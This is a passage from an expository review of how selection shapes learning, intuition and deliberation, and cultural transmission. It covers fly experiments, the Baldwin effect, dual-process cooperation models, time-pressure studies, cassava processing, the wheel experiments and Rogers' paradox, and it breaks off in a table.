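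Her other fly experiment varied the reliability of smells and colours separately for 40 generations. Flies from environments with reliable smells learned better about smells than about colours, and the reverse held where colours were reliable. So an inherited default can also be a readiness to learn from some kinds of evidence more than others.

### What the ability to learn costs

The calculation so far assumes that the ability to learn doesn't itself lower an animal's success. If it lowers success by c, selection favours learning only when r − c > f, so it favours the inherited rule in more cases. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, kept several populations of flies for 51 generations under conditions meant to favour associative learning (learning that one thing goes with another). The selected flies became better learners, but later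 tests showed that their larvae competed less well than larvae from control populations. This disadvantage didn't depend on whether a fly ever used its ability. Crossing populations within each group didn't change the result, which counts against inbreeding as the explanation.

*An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (2004) concerns a different disadvantage, which a fly suffers only when it has to use its learning ability repeatedly. In *Learning ability and longevity* (2008), Burger, Kolß and colleagues found that long-lived flies were almost 40% worse at learning early in life, though the difference disappeared with age. Flies bred for better learning had shorter lives.

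These costs seem to vary in size between species. *What are the costs of learning?* found no difference between parasitoid wasps bred for fast learning and control wasps in lifespan, fat reserves, body size or number of eggs. The only sign of a cost was that the fast learners gradually lost their advantage once selection for learning stopped. *Nematode mind* also cautions that a negative correlation between learning and a trait such as fertility need not mean that the two compete for the same resources.

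### How learning can guide selection

Selection can gain information only if some rules in the population do better than others. If a rule helps only when it is exactly right, selection cannot favor any rule until the right one appears by chance. Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated this extreme case. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, which can be present or absent. Only one of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations gives any benefit, so an organism with 19 connections right does no better than one with none right. A population of 1,000 that tried combinations at random would need about 1,049 generations on average to find the right one, and mating would then probably break it up.

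Hinton and Nowlan gave each of the 20 genes three possible forms. A 1 makes a connection, a 0 leaves it out, and a ? leaves it to a switch that the organism sets by learning. The right combination consists of 20 connections, all present, so a single 0 makes success impossible. Each organism gets 1,000 random trials of its switches and keeps the settings if it hits on the right combination. According to Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, its fitness is then

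1 + 19 × (1,000 − g) / 1,000

where g is the number of trials it used. An organism that succeeds at once has a fitness of 20, one that succeeds after 500 trials has 10.5, and one that never succeeds has 1. What it learned dies with it, and its offspring inherit the ? genes as they were.

At the start, a quarter of the genes are 1s, a quarter are 0s and half are ?s. About three organisms in 1,000 have no 0s and therefore a chance of success. Belew estimates that about two will succeed in the first generation. That looks too high, because he assumes that they have ten switches each, like the average organism, whereas organisms with no 0s have more than thirteen on average. Allowing for this reduces the estimate to about 0.6, so the first success may take a few generations. The formula also gives the average fitness of an organism whose other genes are all correct:

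| Switches left to learning | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 19.8 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 8 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 13 | 2.1 |

Without learning, fitness is 20 for one combination and 1 for every other. With learning, an organism near that combination gains average fitness each time mutation or mating replaces a ? with a 1, so selection can approach the combination in steps. In the simulations, selection with learning found the right network with far fewer than 2^20 organisms, whereas selection without learning never found it. Learning also keeps the solution from being lost, because a good genotype then leaves more than one good descendant on average instead of fewer than one.

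A thousand organisms with 1,000 trials each still make up to a million trials per generation, roughly the number of possible combinations. At first, 997 of the organisms waste all their trials because they have at least one 0. But much of the search happens through trial and error within lives instead of through births and deaths, and a trial is much faster and takes far less energy than producing a new organism.

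This is an example of the Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. What animals learn can influence what their descendants inherit, without any Lamarckian transfer, because animals whose genes let them learn a useful behaviour have more offspring. This case differs from the argument about change because the best combination never changes in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation. In such a steady environment, a behaviour that each generation had to learn may become innate. This process can stop before every gene is fixed. The table shows that an organism with no switches has an advantage of less than 1% over one with three, so there is very little pressure to fix the last few genes.

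Hinton and Nowlan say that the effect matters only where selection would struggle without it. Where partly right rules already do better than wrong ones, learning can slow selection down. For example, birds that soon learn to correct a poor inherited preference will breed nearly as well as the others, leaving selection little difference to act on. Nobody knows how often real problems resemble a needle in a haystack. The simulated learners only guess, whereas real learners use what earlier attempts taught them, so the simulation probably understates the benefit of learning.

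Hinton and Nowlan also make a more basic assumption, that an organism can recognize the right combination when it finds it. They concede that this ability, or at least an ability to tell when the settings have improved, must come before the Baldwin effect. An animal can learn which berries to eat only if it has inherited some response, such as a liking for sweetness, that makes one outcome better than another.

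## When selection favours thinking over a fixed intuition

An inherited rule gives the same response in every case it covers, and learning helps only once an animal has had some experience. An animal can also inherit the ability to think about the case in front of it, along with a default for when thinking isn't worth the trouble. Both the default and how much effort the animal will put into overriding it can evolve. Researchers who model this call the default "intuition" and the fresh thinking "deliberation". Dual-process theories divide decisions between the two.

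Most of the models are about cooperation, where the same response can be right in one situation and wrong in another that looks just like it. They use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players can give up an amount c so that the other gains a larger amount b. In a single anonymous encounter, a player does better by keeping c (defecting), whatever the other does. If the players keep meeting, cooperating can be better, because a partner who has been cheated stops cooperating.

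### One intuition for two games

Bear and Rand (2016), in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, put agents into a mixture of these situations. Agents meet in random pairs. With probability p the pair plays a repeated game, and with probability 1 − p a one-shot game. The agent's payoffs are:

| Moves | One-shot game | Repeated game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | b − c | b − c |
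| Agent cooperates, partner defects | −c | 0 |
| Agent defects, partner cooperates | b | 0 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column stand for a long series of meetings. In such a series, a cheated player soon stops cooperating, so one side's early gain hardly affects the average.

An agent acting on intuition cannot tell the two games apart, so it has one intuitive move for both. Deliberation reveals which game it is but lowers the agent's payoff by an amount that varies between interactions, since thinking interferes more with other tasks at some moments than at others. Every amount between 0 and d is equally likely. Each agent inherits an intuitive move, a move for each game after deliberation, and a threshold T. It deliberates whenever the reduction would be T or less. Agents with higher payoffs leave more copies of themselves.

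The best threshold follows from the payoffs. Consider an agent that intuitively cooperates, in a population of similar agents. In a repeated game deliberation gains it nothing, because cooperating is already best. In a one-shot game deliberation lets it switch to defection and save c. The saving is the same if the partner cooperates (b instead of b − c) or defects (0 instead of −c). The agent can't know in advance which game it is in, so the expected gain from deliberating is c multiplied by the probability of a one-shot game:

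T = c(1 − p)

Deliberation is worthwhile whenever it costs less than c(1 − p). The agent doesn't have to calculate this threshold, because lineages with thresholds far from it get lower payoffs and die out. It only compares the current cost of deliberating with the threshold it inherited. The model treats that comparison as free and assumes that the agent knows what deliberating would cost, so it leaves out one level of the deliberation regress.

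Suppose that b = 4, c = 1, d = 1 and p = 0.6. Then T is 0.4, and the agent deliberates in 40% of its interactions, at an average cost of 0.2. The expected gain is 0.4 each time, so deliberation leaves the agent 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 better off per interaction than one that always cooperates. It still cooperates in 60% of one-shot games, when thinking happens to be too expensive. These are the average payoffs per interaction, worked out from the table above:

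| Agent | Partner intuitively cooperates and sometimes deliberates | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitively cooperates, sometimes deliberates | 2.44 | −0.32 |
| Always cooperates, never deliberates | 2.36 | −0.40 |
| Always defects, never deliberates | 0.96 | 0 |

Bear and Rand call the agent in the top row a dual-process cooperator and the one in the bottom row an intuitive defector. In a population made up entirely of either, a rare mutant earns less than the residents and can't spread. To predict which of the two selection favours, the models compare their payoffs when both are equally common. Here the dual-process cooperator earns 1.06 and the intuitive defector 0.48. Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017) report in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition* that, with these values of b, c and d, the dual-process cooperator earns more whenever p is above about 0.30. Below that, intuitive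 defectors take over.

Deliberation leaves the whole population worse off. If everyone cooperated without thinking, everyone would earn 3, compared with 2.44 among dual-process cooperators. But a lone deliberator among unthinking cooperators would earn 3.08, so deliberation spreads.

### Why only two strategies survive

After deliberating, an agent does best to defect in a one-shot game, and to cooperate in a repeated game if its partner is likely to cooperate. Useful strategies therefore differ only in their intuitive move and their threshold for deliberating. An agent that cooperates without ever deliberating loses to one that deliberates in the cases where doing so barely reduces its payoff.

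A dual-process agent that acts on intuition loses c(1 − p) on average if it intuitively cooperates, because it gives up c needlessly in one-shot games. If it intuitively defects, it loses p(b − c) on average, because it misses the benefits of repeated cooperation. Cooperating is the better intuition when p is greater than c/b, which is 0.25 in the example.

The table omits the dual-process defector, which defects by intuition but cooperates in repeated games when it deliberates. Deliberating benefits it only if its partner also cooperates, which a partner of the same kind does only after deliberating. If other agents have a threshold of T′, they deliberate in T′/d of interactions, so deliberating is worth p(b − c) × T′/d, or 0.6 × T′ with p = 0.2 and the other values as before. If everyone else has a threshold of 0.5, the best threshold is 0.3. Once everyone has 0.3, the best is 0.18, then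 0.108, and so on until nobody deliberates and the population consists of intuitive defectors.

This race to the bottom can occur only if p(b − c) is less than d. If the payoff lost to deliberation is always small compared with what deliberation can gain in both games, agents that always deliberate can also form a stable population.

### Other distributions of cost

The race also depends on the assumption that every cost is equally likely, because a slightly lower threshold then means proportionally less deliberation. Jagau and van Veelen (2017) showed in *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* that dual-process defectors can evolve under other distributions of cost.

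For example, suppose that deliberating reduces an agent's payoff by 0.1 in four interactions out of five and by 2 in the fifth, while p is still 0.2. If other agents deliberate whenever the reduction is 0.1, they do so 80% of the time, and deliberating is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. That is more than 0.1 and less than 2, so the best policy is to do the same. Such agents earn about 0.30 with one another and lose 0.08 on average when they meet an intuitive defector, who earns nothing from either type. They therefore do better than defectors when the two types are equally common. If the reductions were instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.96, which gives the same average of 0.48, the thresholds below which agents deliberate would fall to zero.

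Bear and Rand concluded that selection never favours dual-process defectors, which use deliberation to override an impulse to defect. That conclusion holds for the uniform distribution of deliberation costs in their model, but nobody has good grounds for thinking that real costs are distributed uniformly. In an announcement for the *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam*, Jagau and van Veelen (2016) mention that hump-shaped distributions, such as the normal distribution, allow dual-process defectors.

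The same announcement describes two other changes to the model. If agents can adjust their behaviour during a game, some will skip deliberation and wait to see whether the partner comes back. If agents can see whether a partner deliberates, they may strategically choose not to deliberate. For instance, an agent that visibly doesn't stop to calculate might be a safer partner.

### Fallible deliberation and perceptive intuition

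Bear and colleagues dropped the assumption that deliberation is always right and that intuition can't tell the two kinds of game apart. If deliberation identifies the game correctly only 90% of the time, it saves c in only 90% of one-shot games, and in 10% of repeated games it leads the agent to defect by mistake and lose b − c. With p = 0.6, the threshold falls from 0.40 to 0.18. At p = 0.75 and above it is zero, and the favoured agent cooperates without ever deliberating, because a mistake in a repeated game loses 3 and a mistake in a one-shot game loses only 1.

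The size of the benefit, b, affects the threshold T only when deliberation is imperfect. With 90% accuracy, raising b from 4 to 6 lowers T from 0.18 to 0.06, because mistaken defection loses more. Agents then cooperate more often in one-shot games when cooperation does more good, which Bear and colleagues say fits experimental data.

They next let intuition respond to cues, such as whether a partner looks like a member of the agent's own group. If intuition is right 75% of the time and deliberation always is, a new strategy, which they call the dual-process attender, succeeds for values of p between about 0.18 and 0.54. It intuitively cooperates when the game seems repeated and defects when it seems one-shot, and it deliberates to correct its intuition. Deliberation can therefore increase cooperation by overriding a mistaken impulse to defect in a repeated game.

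Better intuition can lead to more deliberation. At p = 0.25, agents whose intuition can't pick up cues always defect and never deliberate, because they can't expect a partner to cooperate. If intuition can pick up cues, a partner may cooperate without deliberating, so it becomes worth deliberating to find out whether the game is repeated.

Above p = 0.54, however, selection favours agents that ignore the cue, even though observing it doesn't reduce their payoff. Suppose that p is 0.6 and partners always cooperate in repeated games. An agent that follows the cue without deliberating makes mistakes in a quarter of its games. Its mistakes lose it 0.25 × 0.6 × 3 = 0.45 in repeated games and 0.25 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.10 in one-shot games, or 0.55 in total. An agent that always cooperates loses 0.40. So a rigid default doesn't prove that an animal was incapable of anything subtler.

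### Neighbours, and the objection about altruism

In all these models, agents meet at random. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* (Mosleh and Rand, 2018) instead simulates 100 agents who interact only with their neighbours in a network and sometimes adopt a neighbour's strategy. When agents had few neighbours, dual-process cooperators took over at lower values of p and deliberated less. The pattern was nearly the same on rings and on three kinds of irregular network.

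When agents have few links, those with the same strategy end up next to each other. An agent that saves c by deliberating is then likely to have a neighbour that also deliberates and defects. If a share r of an agent's partners have the same strategy as the agent and the rest are a random sample, the best threshold becomes (c − rb)(1 − p). With r = 0.1 and the earlier values, it falls from 0.40 to 0.24. If r is greater than c/b, deliberating to defect is never worthwhile. Mosleh and Rand likewise report that agents with fewer than b/c neighbours cooperate at every value of p.

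This result depends on how agents acquire strategies. *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (2023) has agents repeat what has worked well for them before instead of copying others. Under this rule, having fewer partners makes it harder for dual-process cooperation to prevail, and agents deliberate more often.

In *Coevolution between the cost of decision and the strategy*, Ohdaira (2019) gives each agent a fixed decision cost, which is deducted from its payoff every round and gives it no information about the game. Agents copy both the move and the cost of their most successful neighbour. After 300 generations on a regular ring, the cost had raised the share of cooperators from 77% to 91%, because defectors with high costs at the edge of a cooperative cluster were more likely to copy the cooperators inside it. On a random network,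 where clusters are hard to form, the share fell from 42% to 33%. Decision costs can therefore affect cooperation even when they don't improve judgement.

Myrseth and Wollbrant, in *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation*, object that Bear and Rand's model rules out altruism. An altruist who works out that a game is one-shot would still want to cooperate. In the model, cooperating in such a game loses c each time, so agents who defect on reflection displace altruists. Any cooperation in one-shot games is then a spillover from a habit that is advantageous elsewhere. Myrseth and Wollbrant point to evidence that people reward and punish others at their own expense, feel sympathy, and get satisfaction from giving. They argue that a useful model needs at least one equilibrium that allows for altruism.

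The objection is correct about the original model, and it matters for whether deliberation makes people selfish. If some people cooperate because they want to help, thinking longer needn't change their minds. The objection applies less to the network version, in which agents sometimes cooperate in one-shot games even after deliberating. Whether that counts as altruism depends on the definition, since cooperators on sparse networks succeed because they mostly meet each other. The original model could still explain part of human cooperation.

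### When planners change their surroundings

So far p and the penalty for thinking have been fixed. In *Evolutionary game dynamics of controlled and automatic decision-making* (Toupo, Strogatz and colleagues, 2015), the population changes the conditions that determine whether selection favours thinking. Automatic agents forage quickly and immediately eat whatever they find. Controlled agents are slower, but they plan and make each find last until the next.

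Planning helps because food has diminishing returns. Eating an amount z in one time step adds z/(a + z) to fitness. If a is 0.8, eating a whole unit at once adds 0.56, while eating a fifth of a unit on each of five steps adds 0.2 per step, for a total of 1.0. If x is the share of controlled agents, ρ the basic chance of finding food in one time step, and β the advantage of being quick, then automatic agents find food with probability ρ(1 + βx) and controlled agents with probability ρ(1 − β(1 − x)).

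If ρ and β are fixed, controlled agents take over when food is scarce and speed matters little, and automatic agents take over when food is plentiful and speed matters a lot. In between, the two types may coexist, or whichever is more common at the start may win.

Toupo and colleagues then let β rise and fall with the share of controlled agents, after a delay. They reason that planners have higher average fitness, so a population with many of them becomes crowded, and crowding rewards speed. These figures follow from their formulas for a = 0.8 and ρ = 0.2:

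| Stage | x | β | Fitness of automatic agents | Fitness of controlled agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few planners, little crowding | near 0 | near 0 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Almost all planners, heavy crowding | near 1 | near 1 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Few planners left, still crowded | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Planners spread until crowding builds up, and then quick agents invade. Planners decline until the crowding eases, and only then recover. If β adjusted quickly instead of after a delay, the population would settle at a stable mixture. For a = 0.8, lasting cycles occur only when ρ is between 0.1 and 0.52 and the delay parameter is above about 104 time units.

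Cycles can also occur if controlled agents make food more plentiful, for instance by inventing better farming methods, because people who find food every day have little need to plan how to ration it. The researchers had already seen cycles in computer simulations where controlled agents followed an optimal consumption plan calculated from past experience, but those simulations were too complicated to show the cause.

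Toupo and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why advanced societies have risen and collapsed. That is speculative, because they did not fit the model to historical data. Their agents are also either automatic or controlled for life, whereas people switch between the two. It is safer to conclude that a population can lose the habit of deliberating without any outside change in its environment.

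### Do people cooperate on impulse?

The models make different predictions about what happens when experimenters get people to think more. The last row follows from the definition of the dual-process defector, and Bear and colleagues give the others:

| Strategy | Effect of deliberation in one-shot games | Effect in repeated games |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive defector | none | none |
| Intuitive cooperator | none | none |
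| Dual-process cooperator | less cooperation | none |
| Dual-process attender | less cooperation | more cooperation |
| Dual-process defector | none | more cooperation |

The social heuristics hypothesis, which Rand and colleagues proposed before the models existed, predicts the third row. It holds that behaviour that usually benefits people becomes an automatic default, which deliberation adjusts to the situation. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) extends the hypothesis to any one-shot game. In this version, people play an equilibrium of the game's everyday counterpart when they act on intuition, and of the game itself when they deliberate.

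Experimenters test this by making some participants decide within seconds, or giving them a second task that takes up their attention, while others have time to think. In an early experiment from Rand's group, with 153 participants, those pushed to decide intuitively cooperated more, by 0.40 standard deviations on average (d = 0.40, 95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.73), though the true effect could have been almost nothing. *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) then combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants. Deliberation reduced cooperation in one-shot dilemmas and had no effect where cooperating could be in a participant's own interest, as the hypothesis predicts, and three statistical tests gave no sign of publication bias.

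The independent evidence is much weaker. Groups unconnected with Rand's ran 12 of the 27 studies in that analysis that used time limits in social dilemmas. *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports that none of these 12 found that time pressure raised cooperation. In 2017, Bouwmeester and colleagues published a replication by 21 laboratories of an experiment in which participants decide how much money to put into a shared pot. Some had to decide within ten seconds and others had to wait. According to *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect*, the effect didn't appear in any single laboratory or in the combined data when the analysis counted all participants in their randomly assigned groups.

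Mosleh and Rand dispute how much this shows, because 66% of participants under time pressure in the replication missed the deadline. If pressure had an effect of 0.40 on the third who answered in time and no effect on the others, the effect over everyone would be about 0.14. But leaving out the late participants would not solve the problem, because it would compare quick deciders with a mixture of quick and slow ones, and quick deciders may be more cooperative to begin with.

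A better solution is an experiment in which nearly everyone meets the deadline. *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports such an experiment, which found more cooperation under time pressure. The researchers believed this was the first independent support. Mosleh and Rand cite another preregistered study with the same result. But a later test, *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis*, found no significant effect of time pressure (p = 0.65).

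Other ways of limiting thought sometimes reduce cooperation. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* found that extreme time pressure made people more selfish. It suggests that cooperation rises and then falls as people get more time, because they need a little thought to recognize that a strange laboratory game resembles a familiar situation. *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game* reports that a distracting second task also lowered cooperation.

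*A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* (Gallotti and Grujić, 2018) used decision times from repeated prisoner's dilemmas instead of imposing a time limit. It fitted a model in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary for either cooperation or defection, and a starting point nearer to one boundary represents an intuitive bias. People began with a bias towards cooperation, but deliberation soon outweighed it. Good experiences with a partner strengthened the bias, and a bad one weakened it.

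People may also have different defaults because they live among different people. *Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality* argues that people surrounded by defectors should intuitively defect, so making them think shouldn't change what they do. In Bear and Rand's model, selection likewise favours intuitive defectors when p is low. A small average effect could then hide a larger one among people with cooperative surroundings. This is a reasonable prediction, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute unless researchers measure participants' surroundings before the experiment.

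Together, the experiments support at most a small effect of time pressure on cooperation, and results depend heavily on how the experimenters limit thought. A small effect or none would not refute the evolutionary models, because some of them predict no effect. If deliberation makes mistakes and repeated games are common enough, selection favours people who cooperate in one-shot games without ever deliberating. Altruists who still want to cooperate after thinking would also show no effect. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to make it certain and obvious that nobody will learn of the choice and the players will never meet again. Habitual cooperators should then defect, while altruists should still cooperate.

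## Procedures inherited through culture and followed without understanding

In the network models of cooperation, agents get their intuitive move by copying a neighbour who is doing better, so the process doesn't require genes. People learn many procedures for cooking, building, farming and treating the sick in the same way. They try variants and copy some more often than others. After enough generations, a learner can inherit a procedure that she could not have worked out and cannot explain.

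### Making a poisonous root safe to eat

Cassava is a starchy root and a staple food for hundreds of millions of people. Its bitter varieties, which pests tend to leave alone, contain linamarin, a compound that can release cyanide. Peoples of the Amazon who live on bitter cassava have long known how to make it safe. A typical procedure takes several days:

1. Peel and grate the roots. A living root keeps linamarin apart from the enzyme that breaks it down, and grating brings the two together. The cyanide starts to escape.
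2. Wash and squeeze the pulp, which separates it into fibre, starch and liquid. Water carries off much of the remaining poison.
3. Boil the liquid before anyone drinks it. Hydrogen cyanide evaporates easily, so boiling drives it off.
4. Leave the fibre and starch to stand for a day or two while the enzyme goes on working.
5. Bake them into flat bread, which drives off more of the cyanide.

The order of the steps matters because boiling large pieces of cassava root straight away destroys the enzyme and leaves much of the linamarin in place. But people can follow the steps without knowing about the enzyme, and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich has made cassava processing a standard example of a procedure that works for people who can't explain why.

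It would be very hard for one person to find this procedure by experiment. A large dose of the poison causes vomiting within hours, but smaller doses cause harm over weeks or years, by which time there are many other things to blame. This is a clear case of what Bhui and colleagues call a "wicked" learning environment, where feedback is delayed, incomplete or confounded with other causes. A cook who dropped one step and felt fine would reasonably conclude that the step was unnecessary. Five steps that she can either keep or drop give 32 possible versions, so trying each for a year would take 32 years, and some of the trials would injure her family.

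### How copying can improve what nobody understands

Suppose one cook's method removes 80% of the poison and ten learners copy her. Six copy her exactly, three forget something and remove only 70%, and one, who happens to let the pulp stand longer, removes 85%. The learners average 77.5%, so copying has made the method worse. If the next generation picks its teachers at random, the method will keep getting worse. If it copies the cook whose family is healthiest, it will probably start from 85%. Nobody has to know that the longer wait made the difference, because the learners copy everything their teacher does, including any habits that have no effect.

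According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, copying the people who appear most successful, called payoff-biased learning, lets a culture keep improvements that nobody understands. The same entry says that population size also matters. If each learner has a one in ten chance of stumbling on an improvement, the chance that a group produces at least one in each generation is 27% for three learners, 65% for ten, and 96% for thirty. Small or isolated groups can also lose improvements they already had. Anthropologists think this may have happened in Tasmania, where people stopped making some of their more complex tools.

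Laboratory work supports parts of this account. In the usual experiment, participants take turns modifying an object, such as a paper aeroplane or a basket, each building on what the previous one did. According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, the object is more likely to improve if participants can teach or talk to one another, and if groups are larger or only partly connected.

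Selective copying works only if learners can tell who is doing better, much as Hinton and Nowlan's simulated organisms had to recognize the right combination when they hit on it. A family's good health is weak evidence that it prepares cassava well, because the family may simply be lucky or eat more fish. Nobody recorded how the Amazonian methods developed, so the claim that selective copying produced them is a reconstruction, though a plausible one given how unlikely the alternatives are.

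### The wheel experiments

Maxime Derex and three colleagues tried to observe the process directly in an experiment published in 2019. Students in Lille adjusted a wheel that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could be set at 12 positions, which gives 12^4 = 20,736 possible settings. A wheel speeds up more easily when its weights are near the hub, and it gets a better push when they put its centre of mass higher at the start. The researchers chose the wheel because Western students are known to understand such motion poorly.

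Participants formed 14 chains of five. Each participant had five attempts and could see the previous participant's last two settings and speeds. They earned money for their own speed and the next participant's. Afterwards they predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster.

The first participants in the chains built wheels that reached 123.6 metres per hour on their last attempt, and the fifth participants' wheels reached 145.7. The fastest possible speed was about 154, so the chains closed more than two thirds of the gap. Average scores on the test of understanding did not improve, at 4.60 out of 10 in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth.

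Another 14 chains also passed on a written theory of what made the wheel fast, and their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 participants who inherited a theory, 15 got one about keeping the weights near the hub, 17 got one about the centre of mass, 6 got one covering both, and 18 got something irrelevant. Those who inherited only one of the two correct explanations mostly explored that one, and they did better on test questions about it and worse on questions about the other. A partial explanation can therefore narrow a learner's search. If a procedure has many interacting parts, someone who inherits only the procedure may do better than someone who also inherits a confident but incomplete theory of it.

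The results show that a chain of people can improve a device while the members' test scores stay flat. They can't show that a chain does better than a single persistent student, because neither version had one person make all 25 attempts.

### How much of the work does reasoning do?

Osiurak and Reynaud (2020), in *The elephant in the room*, argue that the emphasis on copying has drawn attention away from a more important ability, technical reasoning, which is the ability to reason about the physical properties of objects. Someone who has cut a tomato with a knife can see that a saw might cut a board, and can imagine the result before trying it. They cite their own group's experiments, in which chains of ten participants built paper aeroplanes or wire towers. Learners' scores on a separate test of technical reasoning best predicted how much a chain improved, whether learners could only watch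 their predecessors or also talk to them.

They also think that the defenders of copying attack a caricature. Someone who copies their uncle's bow in every detail, including details that make no difference, may still have some idea how bows work. Technical knowledge can be wrong and still be useful. Babies of about six months seem to expect an object to stay up if it touches a support at all, and they refine this belief over the following months. On this view, the students in Lille had crude but helpful beliefs about wheels and did not place the weights at random. Derex and colleagues had also noticed that the placement wasn't random, since many of the wheels had a centre of mass in the region that gives the best start.

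The ten-question test may also have underestimated what participants understood. It offered three answers, "wheel 1", "wheel 2" and "no difference", and the third was never right. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, one of the critics recounts that participants may have assumed each answer would be right about equally often. A participant who therefore chose "no difference" a third of the time could score at most about 6.7 out of 10, however well she understood the wheel. The critics built a copy of the wheel in Lyon, wrote longer tests without that option and added a control group that never used the wheel. In their experiment, participants' understanding rose along with the wheel's speed.

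In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (2024), Högberg, Lombard and colleagues ran the task a third time, in Gothenburg, with 90 participants in 18 chains. They kept the ten pairs of wheels, removed the "no difference" option, and graded the participants' written theories from 0 to 4.

| Where | How the researchers measured understanding | Speed along the chain | Understanding along the chain |
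|---|---|---|---|
| Lille | Ten pairs of wheels, with a "no difference" option | rose | flat |
| Lyon | 24-question tests without that option | rose | rose |
| Gothenburg | Ten pairs of wheels without that option | rose | rose slightly |
| Gothenburg | Quality of written theories | rose | rose until the fourth participant |

In the Gothenburg study, people with better theories also built faster wheels, but scores on the test that compared pairs of wheels were unrelated to theory quality or wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed from the start, because participants practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. Theories got worse in the fifth generation, whose members knew that nobody would read what they wrote.

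These results contradict the strong reading of the Lille experiment, that understanding stays flat while technology improves. They don't show that understanding caused the improvement, since people who happened to build fast wheels also had better evidence for their theories. In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, their reply to the 2020 article, Derex and Boyd say that they never denied reasoning a role and claim only that a technology can improve without its users understanding it better. They add that laboratory objects are unrealistically easy to work out by inspection. In the Arctic, a kayak is of little use without warm clothes, harpoons and much else, and nobody has the time and energy to invent all of these alone, even if a clever person could invent any one of them.

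This reply bears on the deliberation regress because inheritance leaves a learner less to reason about. A learner who inherits a working wheel can improve it by reasoning about one weight, which has 11 other positions, while a learner who inherits nothing has 20,736 settings to consider. Both sides can accept that reasoning helps with the small change and that inheritance makes the change small. They still disagree about how special the reasoning is. In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, Heyes notes that Osiurak's group has not settled whether technical reasoning is a distinct way of thinking or ordinary thinking about physical things. She also warns against assuming that Western participants are typical of other societies or of our Stone Age ancestors, and she faults the defenders of copying for saying so little about what goes on in the mind of a person who copies.

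Evidence from people who depend on their tools falls somewhere in between. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) describes Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood's study of the Hadza of northern Tanzania. More than 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and boys start making their own as early as age three. Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, in five camps. They asked, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or the same if the string stood further from the bow, and compared the answers with engineering research. The bow makers understood some of the trade-offs and not others. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out. Some features of the bows seemed to come from custom rather than a wish to improve performance.

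Osiurak and Reynaud could object that technical knowledge is largely unspoken, so an interview will miss some of it. That objection has less force here because the interviewers asked for predictions, not explanations. The lack of any improvement with age is the more telling result. A man who has made and used bows for fifty years has had plenty of chances to work out what he was never taught, but apparently he mostly doesn't need to.

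### Copying steps that do nothing

A learner who can't tell which steps of a procedure matter has to decide which to copy, and deciding takes time too. Children often copy every step. In the usual experiment, an adult performs several actions to get a toy out of a box, some of them plainly useless, such as tapping the lid with a stick. Many children repeat the useless actions too, which psychologists call overimitation.

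It looks foolish, but a simple calculation defends it. Suppose that carrying out one step uses 1 unit of effort, and that leaving out a step that turns out to be necessary loses 50. If s is the probability that the step is necessary, leaving it out loses 50s on average, so the learner should copy it whenever

50s > 1, that is, whenever s is above 2%.

If the loss from leaving out a necessary step is 50 times the effort of doing it, a child who is 95% sure that tapping the lid does nothing should still tap it. With cassava the loss is far greater, so a step is worth copying even if it is much less likely to matter. Copying everything by default also spares the learner from having to examine each step.

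This can't be the full explanation. A child who can see through the box that the stick touches nothing important should be more than 98% sure, and children may also copy to please the adult or to do things the way their group does. Heyes reports that children in Vanuatu copy useless steps more faithfully than children in the United States. If technical reasoning discourages people from copying useless steps, she argues, this difference means people either acquire such reasoning through their culture, as they do literacy, or turn it on and off to suit the occasion.

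### Why copying alone doesn't help a population

In a model that the anthropologist Alan Rogers published in 1988, copying does not make a population better off, even though it takes much less effort than working things out. This result is now known as Rogers' paradox. The following version of the argument uses invented numbers.

Everyone has to choose an act. The best act is worth b. Some people work out which act is best, which uses up c, so they end up with b − c. The others copy somebody from the previous generation at no cost. Between generations there is a probability u that conditions change, and the act that used to be best then becomes worthless. A copier is right only if conditions have stayed the same and the person she copied was right. That person either worked it out or was a copier who happened to be right. If p is the share of copiers and Q the share of them who are right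 on average, then

Q = (1 − u) × [(1 − p) + pQ], which gives Q = (1 − u)(1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − u)).

With b = 10, c = 4 and u = 0.1, people who work it out always end up with 6. Copiers do as follows:

| Share who copy | Average payoff of a copier | Average payoff of the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| almost none | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 8.2 | 7.1 |
| 83% | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 95% | 3.1 | 3.2 |

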